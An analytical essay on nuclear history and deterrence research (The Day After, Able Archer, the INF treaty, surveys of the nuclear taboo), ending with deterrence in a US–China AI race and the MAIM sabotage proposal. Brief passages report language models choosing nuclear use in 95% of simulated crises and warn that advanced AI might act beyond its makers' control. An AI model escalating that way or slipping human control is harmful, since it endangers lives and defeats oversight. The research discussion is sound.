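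Callers to the White House are not a reliable sample either. According to the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983), the script had operators tell callers that nothing was more important to Reagan than preventing nuclear war, and then ask whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of weapons.

### One viewer among 100 million

The film could have moved Reagan even though opinion polls stayed flat. If it had completely changed the minds of 100,000 people, or one viewer in a thousand, a national poll would have moved by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. As president, Reagan could also respond by changing American policy, while most other viewers could only vote, write letters or join a protest.

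Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 10 October, over the objections of his chief of staff. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, quotes his diary entry on it: "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But in the same entry Reagan wrote that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. He was more horrified than before, but he did not come to support the Freeze. Fiske's explanation would predict this, because Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and believed in deterrence.

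Jensen (2021) cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who calls Reagan a "nuclear abolitionist". In a radio address in April 1982, 18 months before he saw the film, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. He had also begun seeking better relations with Moscow, and in February 1983 he held a long private meeting with Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador.

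After seeing the film, Reagan spoke more often and more urgently about abolition. On 11 November he told the Japanese parliament that he dreamed of the day when nuclear weapons would disappear from the earth. A week later, military leaders briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, and in his diary he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". The best evidence that the film stayed with him is in his memoirs, where he wrote that the events in the briefing were in several ways like those in the film.

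Overpeck finds that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy. He went ahead with the missiles in Europe and with missile defence, which he now saw as even more necessary. A historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* suggests that people exaggerate the film's influence because Reagan had been a Hollywood actor, and sees the film more as a reflection of the public mood. Reagan's diary shows that the film affected him, but it seems to have strengthened an aim he already had.

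### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in which commanders practised asking for and receiving permission to use nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new message procedures and came just before the Pershing II deployment. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack, and an exercise would have been good cover for one.

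According to WNYC Studios, the Soviet Union thought the exercise was hiding a real attack and prepared for war. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* says only that the Soviets suspected a ruse. The best evidence for the more alarming account is a secret 1990 review by President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisers, released in 2015. They found that Soviet forces had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces. He later worried that he had made the right decision without knowing how frightened the Soviets were.

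An American intelligence assessment of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles supports this view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) with records from the Soviet Union's allies. Soviet intelligence had watched exercises like Able Archer for years and knew a good deal about this one. Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior Soviet general, later said he did not remember Able Archer but did remember worrying about the larger series of NATO exercises that ended with it.

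There is good evidence that some Soviet units went on alert, but much weaker evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack, and no sign that they came close to ordering one themselves. An alert could be dangerous even if the leaders were calm. If Perroots had put American aircraft on alert in response, Soviet officers could have thought their fears were confirmed.

It is also unclear how much the scare influenced Reagan. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, reported on Moscow's fears, and the British passed the information on. Much of the analysis reached Reagan only in 1984, after he had changed his tone, so intelligence about Soviet fear probably did more to reinforce the change than to cause it.

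### The speech of January 1984

In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue with the Soviet Union and said that reducing the risk of war, especially nuclear war, was his first priority. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much in common.

The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates Reagan's change of course to this speech. He gave it more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused the change. Fischer emphasises the airliner, the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer, all of which made nuclear war seem more real to Reagan. Jack Matlock, an adviser who helped write the speech, maintained that it set out a policy the administration had been working towards for much of 1983.

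Reagan said that American strength now made negotiation possible. With the first new missiles in Europe, he could sound friendlier without seeming to give in. He also faced an election in November. The Freeze had lost in the Senate, but members of Congress were using their control of funding for the MX, a new long-range missile, to demand more flexible arms-control proposals. Reagan would probably have given the speech even without the film, but so many plausible reasons came together within a few months that it is hard to say how much any one contributed.

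### "WarGames", "Threads" and "The War Game"

The clearest case of a film changing policy that year was *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. A review of government computer security followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive setting national policy for protecting government computers.

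Historians can trace each step from *WarGames* to the directive, but not from *The Day After* to the 1987 treaty. Reagan had asked a narrow question that his own officials could answer, and he did not need Soviet consent to act on the answer. However, *WarGames* changed a technical policy and did not lead him to reconsider the nuclear arsenal.

The British film *Threads* (1984) depicts a nuclear attack on Sheffield and the decades of social collapse that follow. City officials trapped in a bunker try to carry out their emergency plan, which proves useless. Drollette calls this a powerful critique of civil defence. But the film came too late to influence Reagan's speech, given eight months earlier, or the refusal of many British councils to take part in a national civil-defence exercise in 1982. No government decision has a documented link to *Threads* like the one between *WarGames* and NSDD-145.

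*The War Game* had even less chance to influence policy when it was new. The BBC commissioned this film about a nuclear attack on Britain, then decided in 1965 that it was too horrifying to broadcast. It played in some cinemas and won an Academy Award, but the BBC did not show it on television until 1985. In the United States, the Justice Department labelled *If You Love This Planet*, a 1982 recording of a speech by Helen Caldicott, foreign propaganda, which gave it a lot of free publicity. The film then won an Academy Award, and its director thanked the department in her acceptance speech. Governments and broadcasters evidently feared the effect of such films on public opinion, but the studies of *The Day After* suggest that they overestimated it.

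### Gorbachev's reasons for a deal

The Soviet Union rejected the zero option under Leonid Brezhnev and Andropov, but Gorbachev eventually accepted a broader version of it. The Soviet leadership had changed more than the American offer, which is strong evidence that Gorbachev's own aims mattered.

Gorbachev wanted to reform a weak economy with heavy military spending. He also believed that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Reagan jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000.

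The Chernobyl disaster came three months after that proposal. A single reactor accident spread radioactive material across Europe and overwhelmed the Soviet emergency services. Gorbachev said on television that it showed what would happen if nuclear war broke out. The accident made a danger he already feared more vivid, as the film had for Reagan, but it also gave him direct evidence of how badly his government would cope.

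In Reykjavik that October, the two leaders discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. They also agreed in outline to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. The deal collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. His hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete had helped bring him to the talks, but it also led him to reject what would have been the largest reduction ever negotiated.

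Gorbachev could still accept a smaller deal if he stopped linking it to missile defence. Scientific advisers such as Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had argued, as George Rathjens had in 1969, that a missile defence would cost less to defeat than to build. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, made a similar case at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the link. This fits Evangelista's argument that scientists influenced Soviet arms control, though Gorbachev also had political reasons. Reagan wanted an agreement too, because a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had badly weakened him.

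Supporters of Reagan's military build-up give the new missiles in Europe much of the credit for the 1987 treaty. The Pershing IIs did give Gorbachev something valuable to bargain for, and he probably would not have scrapped so many Soviet missiles if NATO had had none to remove. But the Soviet Union responded to their arrival in 1983 by breaking off talks, and it took a different Soviet leader to accept the trade that the build-up had made possible.

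### What the treaty eliminated

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. By the June 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

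The two countries burned, blew up, crushed or launched the missiles, but were allowed to remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems first. The treaty affected only a few per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. It mattered more for the kind of weapon it removed, because the Pershing II had given Soviet leaders so little time to judge whether a warning of attack was real.

Inspection began with lists of every missile, launcher and base. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that each base had closed. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to listed sites over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Once a team named a site, the host country had nine hours to take the team there.

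The Soviet SS-25 was a harder problem. The treaty allowed this long-range missile, but part of it looked very much like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25, and could X-ray what left it. Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit. If each country could keep 100 missiles, inspectors who found one would have to count all the others to know whether it broke the limit. Under a ban, any missile they found would be a violation. Inspectors could still miss a hidden missile, but a government could not openly train crews or test missiles without revealing that it was cheating.

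In 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections a year. Gorbachev was willing to accept far more, and in 1986 he let American scientists install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American officials at first demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but they settled for less when the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in secret American factories.

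The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Routine inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not help settle the dispute.

### Fear, deterrence and luck in the 1980s

Public fear contributed to the treaty mainly through the protests that came before the film. The protests gave Reagan a reason to propose the zero option and Congress a reason to press him for results. The protesters failed to stop the missile deployments, and many probably did not expect Reagan's offer to become a treaty. The two leaders' private fear also mattered. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and each had a vivid reminder of the danger.

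Deterrence gave both governments a strong reason not to start a war in 1983, but it also made false alarms more dangerous. Soviet leaders had built a warning system so that they could retaliate in time, and when it gave a false alarm, Petrov had to decide whether an attack had begun. The 1987 treaty came too late to help end that crisis safely, but it removed the missiles that had most shortened the time for such decisions in Europe.

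## Statistical and survey tests of deterrence and the nuclear taboo

Case studies can show what Truman or Kennedy worried about, but not how often nuclear weapons prevent a war. Political scientists have looked for broader evidence in records of all wars between states, public surveys and war games. This evidence is weaker than its precise numbers suggest. Nuclear states have hardly ever fought each other, so one small war can change a statistical result. Survey answers also vary widely depending on how researchers ask the question.

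### Comparing pairs of states

Researchers usually treat each pair of states in each year as a separate case. India and Pakistan in 1999 are one case, and Botswana and Costa Rica in 1999 are another. For each case, researchers record whether the two states fought and whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war between two states fell steeply when both had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were more likely. The results also supported the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent large wars but encourage small ones because each side expects the other to stop short of nuclear war.

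Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and no more or less likely to clash at lower levels. The earlier estimate they disputed implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. If an ordinary pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, a nuclear pair would then fight about once every 2.7 billion years.

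Bell and Miller (2013) attributed this figure to a computational error when they first described their findings. Statistical models can easily produce absurd numbers when one group has no wars, because no estimate of the protective effect is too large to fit the data.

Bell and Miller's data are compatible with nuclear weapons having no effect on war, but with so few cases they may also be compatible with a large effect, so the result does not show that deterrence fails. Bell and Miller add that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and, as Mueller argued, a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive.

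Bell and Miller's findings also differ from Rauchhaus's for pairs of states in which only one has the bomb. They found that these pairs had more low-level conflict but not more wars. They think the additional conflict occurs because new nuclear states expand their interests and quarrel with countries they had not fought before.

### How much depends on Kargil

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, the Pakistani army sent forces across the line that divides Kashmir to seize territory around the Indian town of Kargil. According to War on the Rocks' *The New India Versus the Nuclear Revolution*, Pakistan's generals badly misjudged how India would react. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. If the death toll had been below that threshold, the standard data would contain no war between nuclear states.

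Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010. These pairs provide 1,115 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair observed for one year), compared with 513,622 for pairs without nuclear weapons.

A single war, Kargil, can reverse the apparent result. Suppose that ordinary pairs fight once in every 5,000 pair-years and that nuclear weapons have no effect. We would then expect 0.22 wars in 1,115 pair-years, with an 80% chance of none. Leaving Kargil out would make nuclear weapons look like perfect protection, while counting it would make nuclear pairs look about 4.5 times as prone to war as ordinary ones, so neither conclusion would be safe.

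The choice of comparison matters just as much. Most pairs of states have no reason to fight, so a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica is a poor guide to what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Nuclear pairs had more conflict on average than other pairs, but states with dangerous enemies are also more likely to want nuclear weapons. Yet 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at all, including Britain and France, which are allies.

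Looking only at serious rivals leaves very little data. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict provide 193 pair-years. If such rivals would have fought once a century on average without nuclear weapons, we would expect about two wars in that time, but there would still be a 43% chance of one or none.

Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control to try to make a fairer comparison. They combined several other pairs of countries into an artificial India–Pakistan pair whose record matched the real one before both had the bomb, then compared the two records afterwards. They did the same for China and India and for the United States and North Korea. Only one of the three cases showed the rise in conventional conflict that the stability–instability paradox predicts. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* also criticises Bell and Miller for pooling very different pairs, but its reanalysis finds a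 robust deterrent effect.

Nuclear rivals may also fight through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between nuclear states. This fits the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposing sides in several wars. But they also had allies and interests around the world, which gave them more opportunities for indirect conflict whether or not nuclear weapons encouraged it.

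These studies do not settle whether nuclear deterrence works, because Waltz and Mueller would both expect the near-absence of war between nuclear states. Better statistical methods can correct some errors, but they cannot make up for having so few wars to study.

### How long must the peace last?

The calculation of the odds that the Cold War would pass without nuclear war assumed a constant yearly risk. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines whether a similar assumption fits conventional wars, using a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

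These wars vary enormously in size. Those with more than about 7,000 deaths follow a power law, in which very large wars are rare but not as rare as intuition suggests. Clauset estimates that about 30% of the wars that reach any given size go on to reach ten times that size. A few decades without a huge war may therefore mean very little.

Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years, so large wars seem to have become about half as frequent.

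To test whether this could be chance, Clauset ran many simulations that kept the wars' real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the historical list. About 62% of the simulated histories had a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, although the underlying risk never changed.

This test makes it easier to attribute the peace to chance because it counts a peaceful stretch at any point in the record, although historians had good reasons to look specifically at the years after the Second World War. A stricter test gives a similar result. At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect about 8.5 large wars in 64 years. If large wars occurred independently and at random, the chance of five or fewer would be about 15%, which is still too high to rule out luck.

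Clauset estimated that if large wars continued at one every 12.8 years, it would take about another century after 2003 for the peace to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time.

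Other statisticians have found changes in similar data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) examined the full range of war sizes instead of focusing on the largest wars. It concluded that battle deaths had been less stable than earlier work suggested, and that 1950 was the most likely turning point. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found several changes, including some around the world wars and another in the late twentieth century.

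A turning point in 1950 would come just after the first Soviet atomic test and soon after the creation of the United Nations and NATO, while memories of the Second World War were fresh. We cannot tell from the date alone which of these mattered.

Clauset's calculation covers wars between all states, so it is not a direct test of nuclear deterrence either. Deterrence might have kept the superpowers at peace without affecting most other countries. Clauset suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the global total much the same. His result is a good reason not to infer a general decline in war from the decades since 1945, but it is much weaker evidence about why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight.

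### Al-Qaeda, Iran and the price of restraint

Surveys test the taboo more directly. Approval of Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85% of Americans just after the war to about 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The drop could mean that Americans had come to see nuclear use as wrong, or that they no longer felt the pressures of 1945.

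A survey experiment helps separate these possibilities. Researchers randomly give people different versions of the same story, so differences in the answers should come from the details the researchers changed.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was developing a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about 51% preferred it when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

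Military effectiveness changed many people's answers, which is strong evidence against a strict taboo among the American public. Most people still distinguished between nuclear and conventional weapons, choosing conventional ones when both worked equally well. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. That reasoning is closer to a tradition of non-use than a taboo.

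Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a harder case. In July 2015 they gave different groups within a representative sample of Americans different versions of a story that resembled the end of the war with Japan. Iran had attacked an American warship, and the United States had responded with an invasion that stalled. The president could continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by destroying the city of Mashhad.

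| Attack on Mashhad | Alternative | Preferred the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | Continue the ground war | 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | Continue the ground war | 48% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | Continue the ground war | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | Negotiate a peace | 40% |

Support for killing 100,000 civilians was only 11 percentage points lower with a nuclear bomb than with conventional ones. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support for the nuclear attack by eight points, so the norm against killing civilians seems to have been weak in this scenario too. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear use in a major war, as Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports.

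Even when a negotiated peace was an option, four in ten still preferred to destroy the city, which complicates the idea that people were simply trying to save American soldiers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* interprets this as a sign of vengeance and notes that nine in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of Iran in 2013. Support might have been lower against a less disliked country.

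In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans were unusual by surveying people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Participants read an invented newspaper story about terrorists in Libya who were preparing a chemical attack on the capital of the participant's country. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, describe a version in which a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of destroying the target, compared with 45% for a conventional strike. Either strike would kill 2,700 people, and the terrorist attack would kill about 3,000.

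The French were about as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were more willing. This undermines the idea that Americans are exceptional, but all four countries surveyed have nuclear weapons, so the result may not apply to countries without them.

People's choices also depended heavily on whose lives they counted. If a failed strike in the story meant that the terrorists would certainly attack, the nuclear strike would cause about 3,000 deaths on average: 2,700 from the strike and 300 from the remaining 10% chance of a terrorist attack. Doing nothing would also lead to about 3,000 deaths, and the conventional strike to 4,350. Someone who valued every life equally would have had no reason to prefer the nuclear strike to doing nothing, and a strong reason to reject the conventional strike.

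### A fictional crisis or a general principle

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), adding questions about ethics and the laws of war and varying how the survey introduced them. They found that norms against attacking civilians significantly restrained people. Other researchers found less support for nuclear use when they told participants about its disadvantages. The original experiments may therefore have measured how people respond to a story that stresses military benefits, not how they would respond after a real public debate.

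In a related objection, Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland pointed out in 2023 that ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States show fairly strong opposition to nuclear use, in contrast to the results of *Kettles of Hawks*.

In an ordinary poll in January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italian adults to choose between two statements. The first was that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and using them is always wrong. The second was that they are merely more powerful and using them may sometimes be appropriate. Of the respondents, 81% chose the first, 10% chose the second, and 9% did not answer.

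None of these choices fit people who thought nuclear weapons were fundamentally different but could imagine using them in an extreme emergency. Some of them may have chosen "always wrong" because it came closest to their view. The survey also didn't specify an enemy or any harm that would result from refusing to use the weapons.

Battistelli and Farruggia then asked the 81% for their reasons:

| Main reason | Share of those who said "always wrong" |
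|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51% |
| Possible retaliation | 15% |
| Immoral in itself | 12% |
| Setting a precedent | 8% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| Against international law | 6% |

Only 18% of this group, or about 15% of the whole sample, gave morality itself or the law as their main reason. Most objected to the weapons' effects. A precise weapon that killed few civilians might therefore meet less opposition than the 81% figure suggests. But people who cite harm to civilians may still hold a firm moral rule, since such rules are often based on preventing harm.

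Younger people were more likely to accept nuclear use in some circumstances. So were those who supported both the death penalty and armed self-defence.

Battistelli and Farruggia explain the conflict between the two kinds of survey by distinguishing opinions from attitudes. An ordinary poll records an opinion, a fairly detached judgment about a general principle. An experiment is designed to provoke an attitude, a more emotional response to a particular danger. The same person can sincerely believe that using nuclear weapons is always wrong and still choose to use them in a scenario where terrorists are about to attack the capital.

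The details of the experiments probably also matter more than this explanation allows. The newspaper story in *Kettles of Hawks* had a headline in which military chiefs said a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Real leaders would also hear from allies and from opponents of the strike. Sagan and Valentino reply that their scenarios are, if anything, too mild, because people reading a story feel much less urgency than Americans did in 1945. They are probably right about the urgency, but a real crisis would also bring a fear of retaliation that no survey can reproduce.

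### From the public to the president

Neither kind of survey measures what leaders would do. Respondents answer in minutes and bear no responsibility for the result. A president has advisers, intelligence reports and allies, and may expect to be remembered for the decision.

The surveys are more useful for judging whether voters would punish a president who used nuclear weapons. If many would approve, electoral pressure is a weak safeguard. But a president may refuse to use the weapons even when the public approves. In November 1951, a majority of Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea, and Truman still did not use them. Surveys of the American public cannot test Tannenwald's evidence from that war, which concerns what officials believed and how they expected foreigners to react.

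War games come somewhat closer to real decisions than surveys do. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) used records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons because they worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. This suggests that experienced officials were more cautious than the public in Sagan and Valentino's surveys, and that both deterrence and concern for reputation restrained them.

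The players still knew that nobody would die. Some might have been bolder in a game than in office, while others might have been careful because colleagues and superiors were watching. The organisers also chose the crisis and decided how the enemy would respond, which could make nuclear use look more or less attractive.

In 2026, researchers at King's College London simulated crises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of human leaders. The models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). At first sight, they lacked the restraint that Pauly found among officials.

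The two results can't be compared to measure how much more aggressive language models are than people, because the officials and the models faced different crises under different rules, and Pauly's players had professional reputations to protect. AI Frontiers also points out that there is no data from real nuclear wars to train a model on. The models had to learn about nuclear crises from other material, which may include many stories and strategic scenarios in which somebody uses the weapons. Different instructions or newer models might produce a different result.

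AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Leaders would not want to give up such an important decision, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to make it. This is a convincing reason not to treat the simulations as a forecast, but a leader who keeps the final decision could still be influenced by a system that consistently recommends escalation.

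A better comparison would give officials and language models the same crisis and the same options, then change one detail at a time, such as whether the enemy can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If officials refused to use nuclear weapons in both cases but the models refused only when they faced retaliation, deterrence would explain the models' restraint, while officials would also have other reasons for theirs.

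## Deterrence between states that race to build AI

The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and each has reason to fear what the other could do if it got far ahead. Some researchers think deterrence could restrain them, as it may have restrained the nuclear powers. In the best-known proposal, each side would threaten to sabotage any project that could let the other dominate it. Critics doubt that such threats would work, and some fear they would start a war.

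### What AI shares with nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Most give similar reasons for the comparison. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, could give one state a large advantage over others, and could do harm on a global scale.

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons are just as important. AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one narrow purpose. Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. A trained AI model is a set of computer files that a thief can copy. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, while a state that steals a model needs only enough chips to run it.

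AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima either, and governments still disagree about how dangerous it is. After the bombings of 1945, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. But several of the works overstate the contrast when they describe a united response, since Washington and Moscow could not agree on who should disarm first.

The last difference is that AI itself may be a source of danger. Unlike a warhead, which stays put until somebody launches it, an advanced AI system might act in ways its makers did not intend and could not stop.

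Hatz argues that an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can teach through differences as well as similarities, although critics often conclude that the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. Nuclear strategists have precise terms for threats, thresholds and stability, which help researchers say exactly how a rivalry over AI would differ. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson for AI from the Soviet spies who got past even the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be too close behind to give them time.

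Hatz chose only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of their writers had already found the analogy useful. But her point about differences does not depend on that sample, and the main proposal for deterrence is a good test of it.

### Company heads who decide alone

Deterrence theory usually assumes that a government controls the thing its rival fears. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions whether this is true of AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this with the power of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to release models that other people could later misuse to harm millions.

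Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision.

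But Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy can also mislead. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that the government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

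Private control also complicates deterrence between states. China could threaten the American government over a project that a company started for commercial reasons. The president would then need to find out what the company was doing and have the legal power to stop it. Truman did not have this problem, because his government owned the bombs and the factories.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

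Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They start from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, could develop new weapons faster than any rival could respond. That state might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

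Rivals would have no reason to trust a state's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would try to disable its project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack data centres physically. If every government expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) focus on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They distinguish this from AI that helps human researchers, and MAIM is not meant to stop all AI development. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and people might lose control at that stage.

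The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the feared project was finished. The threat of sabotage would discourage a state mainly because its project would probably fail, which is closer to what Waltz called defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. George Eliot's 1949 proposal to threaten Soviet atomic plants and the Kennedy government's interest in stopping the Chinese bomb are earlier parallels, but neither led to an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them, so the Iranian case is weak evidence of whether either would risk sabotaging the other.

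### A two-thirds chance of sabotage

In the simple deterrence condition, a state holds back if the chance of punishment exceeds its gain divided by the sum of its gain and loss. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from superintelligence and lose 50 if its project were sabotaged, mostly in wasted money and time. The chance that a rival detects the project and successfully sabotages it must then exceed two-thirds, compared with about 1% in the nuclear example.

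| Threat | Gain if the attempt succeeds | Loss if the threat is carried out | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Sabotage of the project | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Sabotage, with world dominance as the prize | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Sabotage and wider attacks | 100 | 900 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why sabotage is a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. For sabotage to work, a rival must also discover the project in time, decide to act and succeed in disabling it. If the chances of these are 90%, 90% and 80%, the overall chance is only about 65%. A threat of sabotage that uncertain probably won't deter a state, even though an uncertain threat of nuclear retaliation can.

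A sabotaged project can also start again. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. Developers could restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If each attempt to build superintelligence had a one-third chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed would be about 70%.

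MIRI's author also took part in role-playing exercises about an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but did not stop it. The author admits this is a limited sample.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up a project is about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if the chance of sabotage is close to 100%.

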